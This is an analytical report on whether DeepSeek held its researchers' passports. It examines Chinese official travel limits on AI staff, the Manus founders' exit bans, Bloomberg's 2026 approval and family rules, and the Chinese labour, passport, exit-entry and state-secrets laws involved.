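This advice comes with a reporting requirement, and the interview afterwards makes it more demanding than a form listing destination and dates. If Zhao, the hypothetical engineer, went to a conference in Boston on these terms, she would know that she had to account for her conversations, and she might well skip dinner with a team from Google.

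According to Timsina, officials feared that experts abroad might give away confidential information about China's progress in AI, and that the United States might have an executive detained to use as a bargaining chip. The Journal compared such a detention to the case of Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive at the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, whom Canada arrested in 2018 at the request of the United States.

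The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* lists two more fears: that American companies might obtain Chinese technology through acquisitions or licences, and that skilled people might move abroad. Neither Timsina nor Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* attributes these fears to officials, so The Decoder may have taken them from an outside analyst the Journal quoted.

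Holding passports suits some of these fears better than others, so it matters which were real. An official worried about arrests would want well-known executives to avoid countries that might arrest them, which would require contacting only a few dozen people. Leaks are a wider problem, since a researcher could reveal secrets in any country. An official who feared emigration would want to stop ordinary researchers from leaving for any country, and collecting their passports does that. The rule at DeepSeek therefore best fits the fear of emigration, which is one of the two fears with the weakest support.

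The Journal reported that Liang declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and that another founder of a major Chinese AI startup cancelled a visit to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. Asia Business Daily presents both as results of the official guidance. But Timsina gives no reason for Liang's refusal, and Liang may simply have been busy, since DeepSeek had released R1 only three weeks before the summit. The other founder's case is more telling because officials were already stopping individual trips before R1, when few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek. This makes it more plausible that they spoke to DeepSeek about travel once it was famous.

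Officials gave this advice in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, among other places. Within two weeks, The Information reported that DeepSeek's executives had restricted their own researchers. This closeness in time and place is the best evidence for state direction in any of the four reports. A provincial official may have asked Liang to collect the passports. But Liang may also have heard the general advice about leaks and decided on his own to be stricter with staff than officials had been with executives. In that case the restriction would be company policy, even if official anxiety had prompted it.

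The government's advice and DeepSeek's rule also differ in ways that a simple government order would not explain. Officials were mostly concerned about prominent people and about travel to the United States and its allies, and they left the final decision to the traveller. DeepSeek's rule applied to research staff and, if the company did hold their passports, covered every destination and let the company decide whether they could travel.

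### The exit bans on Manus's founders

Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks with little prompting. According to Fortune (2026), the company began in Beijing and announced in July 2025 that it had moved its office to Singapore. In December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus and that the startup would close its operations in China. Chinese authorities quickly said they would review the sale, noting that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology.

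The Financial Times reported on 25 March 2026 that two of Manus's founders could no longer leave China. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) summarises the story. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, had summoned Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, to a meeting in Beijing that month. Both were based in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave the country.

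Bloomberg Law attributes the account to three people. The opening of the Financial Times article, reproduced in OODA Loop's *China reviews $2bn Manus sale to Meta*, attributes the summons and questioning to three people, but the ban to only two of them. According to Caixin Global's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian told a briefing the next day that the ministry was unaware of the matter. His statement neither confirmed nor denied the ban, and the planning agency would know more about it than the foreign ministry.

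The ban affected Xiao and Ji much as losing their passports would have, but officials did not need their employer's help to impose it. Passport holding requires a willing employer, but it can cover a hundred people without officials opening a file on any of them. The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* reports that Manus was looking for lawyers and consultants to resolve the matter, and that Meta insisted the purchase was legal.

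The planning agency blocked the sale in April. In August the Financial Times reported that Beijing intended to lift the travel ban once Manus and Meta had undone the deal, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). Xiao had told staff to expect a return to Singapore soon. According to Now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, regulators had also assured Manus that its business would not suffer after the separation.

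Manus became independent again on 1 September. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reports that earlier shareholders, including Tencent, had bought the company back from Meta for $2 billion, and that Xiao, Ji and Zhang Tao, the third member of the founding team, were back in charge. That seems to meet Beijing's condition, but it does not prove that Xiao or Ji has since left China.

The bans gave officials leverage over a transaction, and they had a natural end. As far as anyone has reported, neither was true of the DeepSeek rule, which applied to employees who had not been accused of anything, at a company that had not agreed to be sold.

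The Manus case therefore adds very little to the passport claim. Fortune notes that Beijing routinely stops people from leaving when they may face an investigation, so officials might have done the same to the founders of a shipping company. The case also slightly weakens one argument that the state directed DeepSeek to hold passports, which is that officials had no other way to keep researchers in China. In 2026, at least, they could keep two executives in the country against their employer's wishes, though doing the same to a hundred researchers under no investigation would have been much harder to justify.

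### The approval requirement of May 2026

Bloomberg's story of 26 May 2026 bears most directly on DeepSeek because it names the company. In the full text, carried by ThePrint, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that government agencies had begun requiring people who do advanced AI work, and whom the agencies consider strategically important, to get approval from "relevant authorities" before going abroad. Officials had already informed some startup founders, researchers and executives.

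Bloomberg's story says the people affected work at private firms "such as" Alibaba and DeepSeek. It doesn't say how many are affected at either company, so the limits at DeepSeek could cover Liang and two or three senior researchers, or most of the staff who train models. Its sources could not say how widely the limits would apply across the industry, how senior a person had to be, or which jobs officials might add later.

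Officials were choosing people individually, based on their importance to the country. The list could include a 26-year-old engineer who had found a much cheaper way to train a model, but not the head of marketing. If Zhao left DeepSeek for Alibaba, she would presumably still need approval to travel, but DeepSeek would have no obvious reason to keep her passport. The approval requirement and passport holding would therefore restrict somewhat different groups of people, even at the same company.

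Beijing had for years limited travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms. According to Bloomberg, extending such limits to private companies was unusual. Some private-sector engineers had been required to report their trips "for some time", though they had not "necessarily" needed approval. Together with the Journal's account of executives reporting their plans in early 2025, this suggests that officials first relied on advice and reporting, then added a requirement for permission in 2026, although the word "necessarily" leaves open the possibility that a few people needed approval earlier.

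If that sequence is right, DeepSeek's rule of March 2025 was stricter than what the state generally asked of private AI engineers at the time. The company probably either went further than officials required or received a request that didn't apply to the whole industry. Both are plausible, because DeepSeek's sudden fame gave its founder and the provincial government a reason to treat it as a special case.

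Bloomberg also notes that travel restrictions could make it harder for Chinese AI firms to recruit and keep talented people, and that engineers with international ambitions might go abroad earlier in their careers to avoid them. The problem is worse for a company that acts alone. If important people at every firm need approval to travel, no lab gains much of an advantage in hiring, but an engineer who disliked DeepSeek's rule in March 2025 could have gone to Alibaba in the same city. This is only a modest reason to suspect that DeepSeek did not want the rule, because after R1 the company could probably lose a few applicants without much harm, and it may have thought losing its existing staff was the greater danger.

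Bloomberg does not name the agency that decides on travel requests, say how long a decision takes, or mention anyone whose request officials refused. It also does not make clear whether the traveller or the employer applies, which matters for passports. If Zhao's lab has to submit her request, the personnel department might keep her passport with the paperwork for convenience. If she submits it herself, the lab does not need to be involved.

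Reuters relayed the story the same day. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) notes that the agency could not immediately verify it. The approval requirement therefore rested on Bloomberg's reporting alone, though news agencies often say this when they repeat a competitor's exclusive within hours, and it does not suggest that Reuters found anything wrong. The other articles that week retold the story, some with additions such as The Next Web's claim about surrendered passports.

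Bloomberg's account is nonetheless probably right in outline. It goes only slightly beyond what the Journal had reported fourteen months earlier, and the reporters say what their sources did not know. The number of people affected is the least certain part.

### Spouses and children

In a further story on 28 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese agencies had recently begun telling prominent startup founders, heads of strategically important companies in AI-related fields, and others about wider travel restrictions. It said the spouses and children of AI and chip executives whose work officials considered "paramount to state security" now needed Beijing's approval even for short trips abroad. The Business Times carried the story as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

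Bloomberg's sources did not know whether the requirement covered the families of everyone on the list, and they expected officials to keep adding names. Internetua, a Ukrainian news site that summarises the story, reports that, according to two of the sources, agencies had already told several specialists that their relatives' trips needed clearance.

Bloomberg's story mentions DeepSeek only when referring to Bloomberg's May report. Liang fits the description of a prominent startup founder, but the story does not name him, and saying that the rule applies to the family of anyone at DeepSeek would be a guess.

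The purpose of the family rule is easier to infer than that of the earlier measures. Officials may want to prevent a family from settling abroad first, with the executive joining them later on what looks like a business trip, or they may want any executive who does travel to have a strong reason to come back. They are probably not worried about what the relatives might reveal, since an executive's children, or a husband who teaches in a primary school, would not know how to train a language model. By September 2026, then, officials seem to have been worried about emigration, which was one of the doubtful fears in coverage of the Journal's story.

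The family rule also shows that the approval requirement does not depend entirely on employers holding passports, since a company can ask an engineer for her passport but would have a hard time asking for her child's. Officials must have some other way of getting families to comply, even if it is only that families know ignoring a government notice would damage the executive's career.

Bloomberg describes the new exit and entry regulation, in force since 15 September, as a separate development. The two are easy to confuse because both concern technology and they came within a fortnight of each other. The Business Times' *China tightens travel curbs for citizens deemed potential tech security threats* (2026) opens by saying that the regulation bars citizens whom the authorities consider a potential threat to technology security. It later specifies that the regulation targets violations of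 export controls, or of technology import and export rules, that may endanger industrial or technological security. 黃 describes the same two conditions. The regulation also imposes an exit ban of six months to three years on citizens who return after committing illegal acts abroad that harm national security or interests.

On that description, Zhao could receive an exit ban on this ground only after breaking a rule, not just for knowing how DeepSeek trains its models. The approval requirement applies to her because of what she knows, even if she has broken no rules. Neither source reports that every leading AI researcher in China now faces an exit ban, though someone who confused the two restrictions could easily conclude that.

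The passport claim is from early 2025, but Bloomberg twice dates the formal limits on private AI staff to 2026. In September, it wrote that China had restricted travel by leading people at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek "since earlier in 2026". Internetua translates this as since the beginning of 2026, which is more precise than the English. The requirement could have started in January or as late as May. No newer report on the requirement seems to have appeared by early December.

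### From government limits to DeepSeek's passports

The state probably restricts travel by DeepSeek's staff, and the staff probably gave up their passports, but the formal state requirement seems to have come too late to explain DeepSeek's passport rule of early 2025. If officials were behind that rule, they most likely acted through the kind of informal contact that the Journal described. The Journal's story is therefore more relevant to DeepSeek's passports than the two Bloomberg stories, although it describes a much milder measure.

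The approval requirement can also work without anyone holding passports. If an agency put Zhao on its list, it could expect her to obey because she has a job and a family in Hangzhou and would have to face officials when she returned. It could also ask her lab to lock up her passport, as state-owned firms do with their executives, but Bloomberg does not report that officials asked private firms to do this.

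Alibaba, which is also based in Hangzhou, would have been an obvious choice if Zhejiang officials had wanted AI labs to hold employees' passports in early 2025, but no known report from that time describes Alibaba doing this. Reporters could have missed it because they were focused on DeepSeek that spring. Still, the lack of reports is more consistent with a decision by DeepSeek, or a request to DeepSeek alone, than with a provincial campaign.

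By a rough calculation, the 2026 reports of a formal approval requirement might raise a reader's estimate that officials had asked for DeepSeek's passport rule from 40 to about 47 percent. This assumes that the reader's estimate was 40 percent before Bloomberg's May story. It also assumes that the chance of a formal requirement by May 2026 was 60 percent if officials had asked for the rule and 45 percent if they had not. The second figure is still high because officials were plainly worried about AI staff going abroad in any case.

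The inputs are invented, and a reader might reasonably choose a wider gap. But to go from 40 to 80 percent, that reader would have to think the approval requirement was six times as likely if officials were behind the passport rule as if they were not. That is hard to defend, because the Journal reported strong official concern about travel before anyone mentioned DeepSeek's passports.

Better evidence would come from someone who knew how the two measures were connected, such as a manager at a private lab describing an agency's request for employees' passports, or a DeepSeek researcher who recalled getting a passport back once the official list took over. No report so far includes either kind of account.

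## Chinese law and practice on employers holding passports

A private employer in China may not keep its workers' passports against their will, and none of the four relevant laws makes an exception for trade secrets. State employers have nevertheless collected passports for years. The laws are therefore weak evidence of whether DeepSeek had such a rule, but they help establish who had the power to order one and what documents it would have produced.

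| Law | Version in force | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Labour Contract Law | Amended December 2012, in force since July 2013 | Article 9: employers may not keep workers' identity cards or other documents |
| Passport Law | Adopted April 2006, in force since January 2007 | Article 2: nobody may unlawfully hold a passport |
| Exit and Entry Administration Law | In force since July 2013 | Article 12: grounds for stopping a citizen from leaving |
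| State Secrets Law | Revised February 2024, in force since May 2024 | Article 45: secret-related personnel need approval to go abroad |

These versions were in force in March 2025 and still seem to be. The legislature's 2026 work plan, as amended in April, lists the Exit and Entry Administration Law only for preparatory study and does not list the other three for revision.

### The ban on keeping documents

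Article 9 of the *Labor Contract Law of China (2012)* bars an employer that recruits a worker from keeping the worker's identity card "or other certificates". The Chinese word for certificates is *zhengjian*, which the *Passport Law of the People's Republic of China* (2006) also uses to define a passport, so it would be hard to argue that passports fall outside the ban.

The word "recruits" in Article 9 of the Labour Contract Law leaves more room for argument. DeepSeek reportedly imposed its rule on people it had already hired, and its lawyers could say that the article covers only the hiring stage. That argument seems weak, since it would let any employer collect passports as soon as it had finished hiring someone. In any case, Article 2 of the Passport Law has no such limit and forbids any organisation or individual to hold a passport unlawfully. DeepSeek presumably signed the employment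 contracts, so High-Flyer might not count as the employer under the Labour Contract Law, but the Passport Law would still apply to it if it held the passports.

The penalties are mild. Article 84 of the *Labor Contract Law* (National People's Congress English text, 2015) requires the local labour department to order the employer to return the document by a deadline and to impose a penalty under "relevant laws". The Passport Law, the obvious candidate, sets no fine for an employer that keeps a genuine passport. Its penalty articles, 17 to 20, deal with fraud, forgery and misconduct by passport officials.

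Article 84 sets a fine of 500 to 2,000 yuan per person for employers who take money or valuables from workers as security, or who keep a departing worker's personal file or belongings. This fine is easy to mistake for the penalty for keeping documents. Even if an inspector applied it to the passports of 100 DeepSeek researchers, the company would pay at most 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, which would be unlikely to deter it if it thought its security was at stake.

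Zhao, the hypothetical engineer, could complain to the labour department, go to arbitration or sue. Courts in Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, do rule against technology companies. An appeals court there awarded more than 260,000 yuan to a supervisor whom a financial technology firm had demoted and dismissed after AI took over the work, according to the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026). But that supervisor had already lost the job, and someone with a well-paid post at a famous lab has much more to lose by suing over a passport.

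An employee whose company holds her passport could also try to replace it. The Passport Law lets a holder apply for a new passport if the old one is lost or for some other good reason, and the police normally have 15 days to issue one. It's unclear whether they would accept "my employer has it" as a good reason. If she told them she had lost it, she would risk a fine of 2,000 to 5,000 yuan for obtaining a passport by deception, which is a more definite penalty than her employer faces for keeping the original.

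### Who can stop a citizen from leaving

Article 12 of the *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (English text of 2018) has six grounds for stopping a citizen at the border:

1. The person has no valid travel documents, or evades inspection.
2. The person is serving a criminal sentence, or is a suspect or defendant in a criminal case.
3. The person is involved in an unsettled civil case and a court has decided against travel.
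4. The person is still serving a ban for an earlier border or immigration offence.
5. The person may endanger national security or interests, and a department of the State Council, China's central government, has decided against travel.
6. Another law or administrative regulation forbids the person to leave.

An employer's wishes are not among these grounds. But an employer who holds Zhao's passport can indirectly stop her from leaving, because the first ground bars her from crossing the border without it, regardless of who has it.

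The fifth ground best fits an AI researcher who has done nothing wrong, but only a central department can use it. If officials in Zhejiang had wanted to keep DeepSeek's researchers in China in early 2025, they would have had to persuade a department in Beijing to bar each person from leaving, or find another way. They also could not have collected the passports themselves, because Article 15 of the Passport Law gives that power to courts, prosecutors, the police, state security and supervision bodies, and only over people involved in a case they are handling. Asking the company to keep the passports would have been far easier. That gives officials a motive for an informal request and makes one more plausible, but it does not show that they made one.

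The State Council's regulation of September 2026, known as Order 841, came about eighteen months after the DeepSeek rule, so it cannot explain that rule. It gives provinces a formal role that they lacked under Article 12. According to Mok's *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (2026), a provincial government may now impose the regulation's exit ban on its own residents for offences committed abroad, once a Chinese diplomatic mission has verified the offence.

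Commentators disagree about how far the regulation reaches. Associated Press' *China to enforce exit bans to protect national security* (2026), like most coverage, describes the regulation's technology provision as applying only to people who break trade rules. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for information on export controls, reads Article 4 more widely, as a clear legal basis for stopping anyone who may endanger national security from leaving, whether or not they have broken trade rules. The wider reading would change less than it seems to, because the fifth ground in Article 12 already allowed this. Song and Guan write in *841 号令深度解读* (2026), the Chinese version of their commentary, that the regulation adds no general requirement for approval to leave the country.

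### Secret-related personnel

The State Secrets Law is the only one of the four laws under which a person's job can mean they need permission to travel abroad. Article 2 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines state secrets as matters with a vital bearing on national security and interests, identified by legal procedures and restricted to a limited number of people for a limited time. Article 13 includes scientific and technological secrets. A method for training a language model could therefore be a state secret, but only after someone with the authority to classify it has done so.

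Article 17 of China's State Secrets Law lets central and provincial bodies, and organisations they authorise, classify information at all three levels of secrecy. City-level bodies can use the lower two. Under the Implementing Regulations, in force since September 2024, an organisation with a doubtful case that the official lists do not cover proposes a level, starts protecting the information, and reports to the authorities within ten working days. The secrecy department then has ten working days to decide.

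DeepSeek reportedly made the rule because staff might leak trade secrets "or even state secrets", which would be consistent with a company waiting for such a decision. But the wait should last only about a month. The procedure is also for state bodies and organisations that already handle state secrets, and no report says that DeepSeek was one.

Employers decide which staff are secret-related. Article 43 of the State Secrets Law applies the term to people who work in secret-related posts, and divides them into core, important and ordinary personnel. Under Article 50 of the regulations, the organisation identifies the posts, and its personnel department screens each candidate before the person starts. The police and state security may help if asked. Designation is therefore a company decision that applies a state restriction. A researcher who said "the company put me on the list" would be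 right, even though the list exists because of the State Secrets Law.

Staff of a private company can qualify, because Article 41 covers enterprises that do secret-related work and does not distinguish between state and private ownership. Some kinds of work, such as weapons research and building classified computer systems, need a licence. Article 47 of the regulations sets general conditions for companies. Among other things, a company must have existed in China for at least a year and had no leaks in the past year, and the people doing the work must be Chinese nationals. DeepSeek, founded in July 2023, met the one-year condition by early 2025.

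It is unclear whether DeepSeek did any secret-related work. Training and publishing a chatbot is not secret-related in itself, though work under a contract with a ministry might be. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* describes the 2024 changes as mainly affecting government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets. DeepSeek could have become such an enterprise after R1 if an authority had classified its unpublished research, but that would be a large step for a company whose business was releasing models publicly.

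For those who do qualify, the rules on travel are strict:

- **Before a trip.** Article 45 requires approval from the relevant authorities, who must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security or cause serious loss to national interests. Under Article 52 of the regulations, the employer's personnel and secrecy offices first give an opinion, and the person must have secrecy training.
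- **After a trip.** The person must promptly report on what happened abroad.
- **After leaving the post.** Article 46 imposes a cooling-off period, whose length the employer sets, during which the person may not take a job or go abroad in breach of the secrecy rules.

English commentary sometimes gets the article numbers wrong. *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (Ross, 2024) cites Article 46 for the approval to go abroad, which is in Article 45. The duties in these two articles were not new in 2024. According to CISTEC's 2024 commentary, the articles derive from Articles 37 and 38 of the previous version, so they cannot explain why DeepSeek would have changed its practice in early 2025.

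The post-trip report resembles the interviews that The Wall Street Journal described for AI executives returning from the United States. Officials may have applied a familiar procedure to people nobody had designated. The legal basis for the approval requirement that Bloomberg reported in 2026 is unclear. The requirement fits the State Secrets Law less well, because Bloomberg reported that government agencies chose the individuals, while under the law an employer designates posts.

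### Passport custody in the public sector

Employers in China routinely hold some types of passport. China issues special passports for official trips, and under Article 8 of the Passport Law the traveller's employer applies for them. *Chinese passport*, a copy of a Wikipedia article and so a weak source, adds that the employer must keep one type, the passport for public affairs, and that the holder must hand it back within a month of returning to China.

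Zhao has an ordinary passport, which she applied to the police for herself and can use for a conference or a holiday. Public employers, including state-owned firms, also hold employees' ordinary passports, and according to Fortune they have done so for years. The number of employees affected has probably grown. *China Limits Public Employees’ Travel, Clamps Down on Students Abroad* (Wong, 2025) reported in August 2025 that the government had stepped up restrictions on public-sector workers, including teachers at state schools. That report, from a news site in northern Thailand, is weak evidence of how far or how fast the practice has spread.

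Chinese law treats state employees differently, starting with the passport application. Under Article 6 of the Passport Law, a state functionary who wants an ordinary passport for a private trip must submit extra documents. Public employers also have a practical reason to keep passports. Border officers do not enforce an employer's internal travel rules on their own initiative, but an employer that holds the passport can prevent the trip without them.

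This history is compatible with either account of DeepSeek. A personnel manager in Hangzhou would very likely know someone at a university or state bank who had to ask for their passport before a holiday, and could have copied the practice without any official instruction. An official who wanted to keep researchers in China would have thought of it just as easily.

The Labour Contract Law applies to enterprises, including state firms. Article 9 therefore appears to bar a state firm from keeping the passport of an employee on an ordinary labour contract, unless a special rule for state personnel allows it. If such visible employers have collected passports for years, a private company might reasonably have concluded that nobody would object.

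### If High-Flyer acted alone

If Liang, worried about rivals after R1, told the personnel department to collect researchers' passports without any official suggesting it, this would probably violate the Passport Law. It would probably also violate the Labour Contract Law if DeepSeek itself collected them. Protecting trade secrets would not justify the collection, because the Labour Contract Law already provides other means. Articles 23 and 24 allow confidentiality agreements and let a company bar senior technical staff from joining a competitor for up to two years after they leave, as long as it pays them monthly. The company can also decline to send employees abroad for work. But a ban on joining competitors is hard to enforce against someone who has moved abroad, which may be why an employer would want something stronger.

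An employee's consent would probably not make the rule lawful. Under Article 26, a contract term is void if it conflicts with mandatory law or takes away a worker's rights, so Zhao could sign a clause surrendering her passport and still be entitled to have it back. The company would not be detaining her passport if she had asked the personnel department to look after it and could collect it whenever she wanted without giving a reason. The arrangement that the outlets describe does not sound like safekeeping of that kind, although nobody has reported a case in which the company refused to return a passport.

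A properly adopted rule would leave written records. Article 4 requires an employer to discuss rules that directly affect workers' interests with the staff or their representatives, consult on them, and then publish them or tell the staff. At a company of about 130 people, most employees would have seen the text. But a company with a lawyer would recognize the risk of circulating a notice that contradicts Article 9, and would probably have a manager ask each researcher in person instead. The only document might then be a personnel department list of employees whose passports the company held.

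The company also could not lawfully apply such a rule after the job ends. Zhao can resign with 30 days' notice. Once she has left, the company has no argument for keeping her passport, and it might face the fine for keeping a former employee's belongings.

### If the company had designated staff as secret-related

In this case much of what the outlets describe would be lawful. Zhao would need approval for every trip abroad, including a family holiday, and the company would be legally required to give its opinion on each request. The law requires this approval for anyone in such a post, whether or not they consent. She could turn down the post beforehand, and the law entitles her to compensation or other suitable treatment if secrecy duties limit her rights.

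It is less clear that the company could keep her passport. Neither the State Secrets Law nor its Implementing Regulations mention passports. More detailed secrecy rules might provide for employers to hold them, which would be convenient for a secrecy office that had to approve every trip. Without such a rule, the general bans would seem to apply here too.

Formal designation is the explanation that would leave the most records. The company would keep a list of secret-related posts, records of each person's screening and training, and a file for every trip, and it would report on its secrecy work each year to the local secrecy department. Outsiders would be unlikely to see any of this, but each researcher would have signed a secrecy pledge. Three people told The Information about the travel restrictions, and their account counts against formal designation, because someone who had signed such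 a pledge would be unlikely to describe the work as something that "could" involve state secrets. They may, however, have been reluctant to mention the pledge to a reporter, or they may not have been among the researchers affected.

Another difficulty is that the rule appeared within eight weeks of R1's release. In that time, an authority would have had to classify some of DeepSeek's work, and the company would have had to set up a secrecy office and screen its researchers. DeepSeek has few enough staff that this was possible, but it would have been quick.

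### If officials asked informally

If a provincial official telephoned Liang and said it would be better if key researchers did not travel for a while, and that the company could look after their passports, the call itself might break no law, since officials can give advice. But on paper the company would have no more power than if it had acted alone. The request would not be a decision by a State Council department under Article 12, nor would it make the official one of the bodies that can take passports under Article 15 of the Passport Law.

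In practice, a company would be safer if the province had asked it to hold the passports, because the labour department that enforces Article 9 is part of local government and its inspectors would be unlikely to pursue the company. Consent would mean even less than before, since Zhao might hand over her passport more readily if her manager hinted that the request came from above, and agreement under that pressure is a poor sign that she was willing.

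There might be no written order, because officials who lack the power to order something have a reason not to write it down. Liang might have kept a note of the call as protection in case staff complained later, and the manager who collected the passports might have known nothing about it.

Song and Guan list the link between technology export controls and staff travel among the main changes in Order 841. Three other lawyers at their firm, Chen, Duan and Xie (2026), in *出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示*, urge companies with business abroad to take their responsibilities for staff travel seriously and to act promptly. A company that followed this advice might require engineers to clear foreign trips with its legal department. The company would have written that rule itself, but only because of the regulation. The lawyers were writing in August 2026, but a founder who read about official warnings in early 2025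 could have reasoned in much the same way.

### What a legal bar can show

Keeping employees' passports is probably unlawful for a private company, so DeepSeek is less likely to have put such a rule in writing where staff could photograph it. The lack of a leaked notice is therefore weak evidence against the practice. The legal ban is also weak evidence against it, because the penalties are small and public employers have long held their employees' passports.

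The law is even less useful for working out who gave the order, because a company would break the same articles whether it acted alone or at an official's request. The legal risk is at most weak evidence that the company didn't act alone. An official's request would offer some protection, but a company that risks little more than an order to return the passports doesn't need much.

Formal designation is the only explanation that an ordinary employee could confirm, by showing a signed secrecy pledge or describing what happened when they resigned. If a former researcher got their passport back on their last day and flew abroad the next week, DeepSeek probably had not designated them. If they had to wait through a cooling-off period under Article 46, that would be strong evidence of designation.

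## What DeepSeek, officials and staff travel show

No current or former DeepSeek employee seems to have described the passport rule under their own name, in Chinese or in English. Neither DeepSeek nor High-Flyer seems to have confirmed or denied it. The remaining evidence consists of some unanswered questions, a few briefings on other subjects, one conference paper and several lists of authors. Most of it is about as consistent with DeepSeek holding passports as with it not holding them.

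### Requests for comment

| Date | Who asked | Who received the question | Subject | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | TechCrunch | DeepSeek | The Information's story | No known reply |
| March 2026 | Reporters at a briefing | Foreign ministry | Exit bans on Manus's founders | Unaware of the matter |
| May 2026 | Bloomberg | DeepSeek and Alibaba | Approval requirement | None |
| May 2026 | Bloomberg | Industry ministry | Approval requirement | None |

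Bloomberg's request for comment in May 2026 is the best documented. Bloomberg's story, as carried by ThePrint, says that representatives of DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond, and neither did the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which had received the request by fax. The story was about the approval requirement, so even a full answer might not have mentioned passports. The ministry may also have had no part in deciding who needs approval.

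There is no record of anyone asking High-Flyer about the passports, although most accounts say it has them. High-Flyer is a hedge fund that manages other people's money, so it may have more reason than DeepSeek to answer a question about its conduct.

### What the foreign ministry talked about instead

When Chinese officials spoke about DeepSeek in early 2025, it was about other countries' actions against it. On 6 February, as several governments restricted its app, a foreign ministry spokesperson told reporters that China had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data "illegally", according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Tackles Evolving Info Security Concerns*. On 10 March, the spokesperson Mao Ning responded to a possible American ban on DeepSeek on government devices by promising to protect the rights of Chinese enterprises, according to Mo (2025) in *China vows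 to safeguard companies amid potential DeepSeek ban*.

Mao gave nearly the same answer on 18 March, four days after the passport story, when Reuters asked about a ban on DeepSeek on devices at the US Commerce Department. The official transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on March 18, 2025* (2025), contains no other questions about DeepSeek and none about passports.

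The briefings around Bloomberg's May 2026 story don't help either. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on May 26, 2026* (2026), Bloomberg's reporter asks about Iranian uranium, a maritime surveillance scheme and bauxite from Guinea, but not about DeepSeek. The timing probably explains this. The ministry's briefings usually start at 3 p.m. Beijing time and Bloomberg published its story at 4:12 p.m., so other reporters could not have read it, and Bloomberg would not have wanted to give away an exclusive.

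The subject is also missing from the transcripts for 27, 28 and 29 May, by which time everyone in the room could have known about it. On 27 May a reporter from Reuters, which had relayed Bloomberg's story the day before, asked about a 68-year-old man who had left China and reached South Korea in a rubber boat. Mao replied, "I'm not familiar with that."

The ministry writes these transcripts and can leave out questions it dislikes, so they don't prove that nobody asked. But an answer would probably have added little. The ministry had said in March that it was unaware of the Manus bans, and would most likely have said the same about AI engineers. A fuller answer would probably have resembled the February one on data, with a spokesperson saying that the government never asks companies to hold passports illegally. That would leave open whether it asks them to hold passports in ways it considers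 legal.

Officials do not seem to have answered Bloomberg's September story about families either. Agencies were already informing the people affected, so they had little need to announce the wider limits publicly.

### How much DeepSeek's silence shows

DeepSeek does sometimes complain about false information. On 6 February 2025 it posted a notice on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, saying that "counterfeit accounts and baseless information" had misled the public. Radio Free Asia's *DeepSeek warns of ‘misinformation’ about its AI chatbot amid bans* points out that the company did not say what the false information was or mention the governments that were banning its app that week.

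Asia Business Daily calls this DeepSeek's first official denial of rumours, but that is an overstatement because most of the notice is practical. DeepSeek wrote that it had accounts on only three platforms, that users should download the app through official channels, and that they should not pay anyone for access to supposed official user groups. The notice shows that DeepSeek will act when impostors try to take its users' money, but it is weak evidence that the company corrects newspaper reports.

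In the notice, DeepSeek also tells readers to rely on its official account for all information about the company. In context, this is about people posting in DeepSeek's name, not a denial of press reports, and it came five weeks before the passport story.

DeepSeek can also speak about a sensitive subject when it wants to. On 3 December 2026 it announced plans to set criteria for restricting public access to its most advanced models, according to The News International's *DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models as global AI safety fears intensify* (2026). But that announcement was about its own products, and it could choose when to make it, whereas a statement about passports would have been about its staff and perhaps the government too.

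Saying nothing was DeepSeek's safest choice whether or not the passport story was true. If the story was false and DeepSeek had denied it in March 2025, reporters would have asked whether its researchers were free to visit the United States. Officials had just advised leading AI researchers against such trips, so almost any answer could have annoyed the officials. If the story was true, confirming it would have meant admitting to something probably unlawful, and perhaps exposing an official's private request.

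DeepSeek's silence is only weak evidence that the passport detail is right. A reader might think the detail is 85 percent likely to be right, and guess that DeepSeek would publicly deny a false story with a probability of 25 percent and a true one with a probability of 5 percent. The lack of a denial would then raise the 85 percent to about 88. A much larger increase would require believing that DeepSeek usually rebuts false reports about politics, and nothing it has published suggests that it does.

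DeepSeek's silence doesn't help determine who was behind the rule. The company would have had a legal reason to keep quiet if it had acted alone, and a political reason if it had acted at an official's request.

### Trips abroad

Official advice might explain Liang's absence from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the passport rule probably doesn't. The summit took place before the rule began or at about the same time. The rule was also for research staff, and Liang, as head of both firms, would have been the one imposing it.

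A better place to look is the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting, a leading conference on language technology, held in Vienna in July 2025. DeepSeek had a prominent paper there, *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which describes a way for a language model to process long texts faster by concentrating on the parts that matter most. Twelve of the fifteen authors, including Liang, give DeepSeek as an affiliation. Underline, a site that hosts conference material, lists the paper as a poster on 29 July, four and a half months after the passport story.

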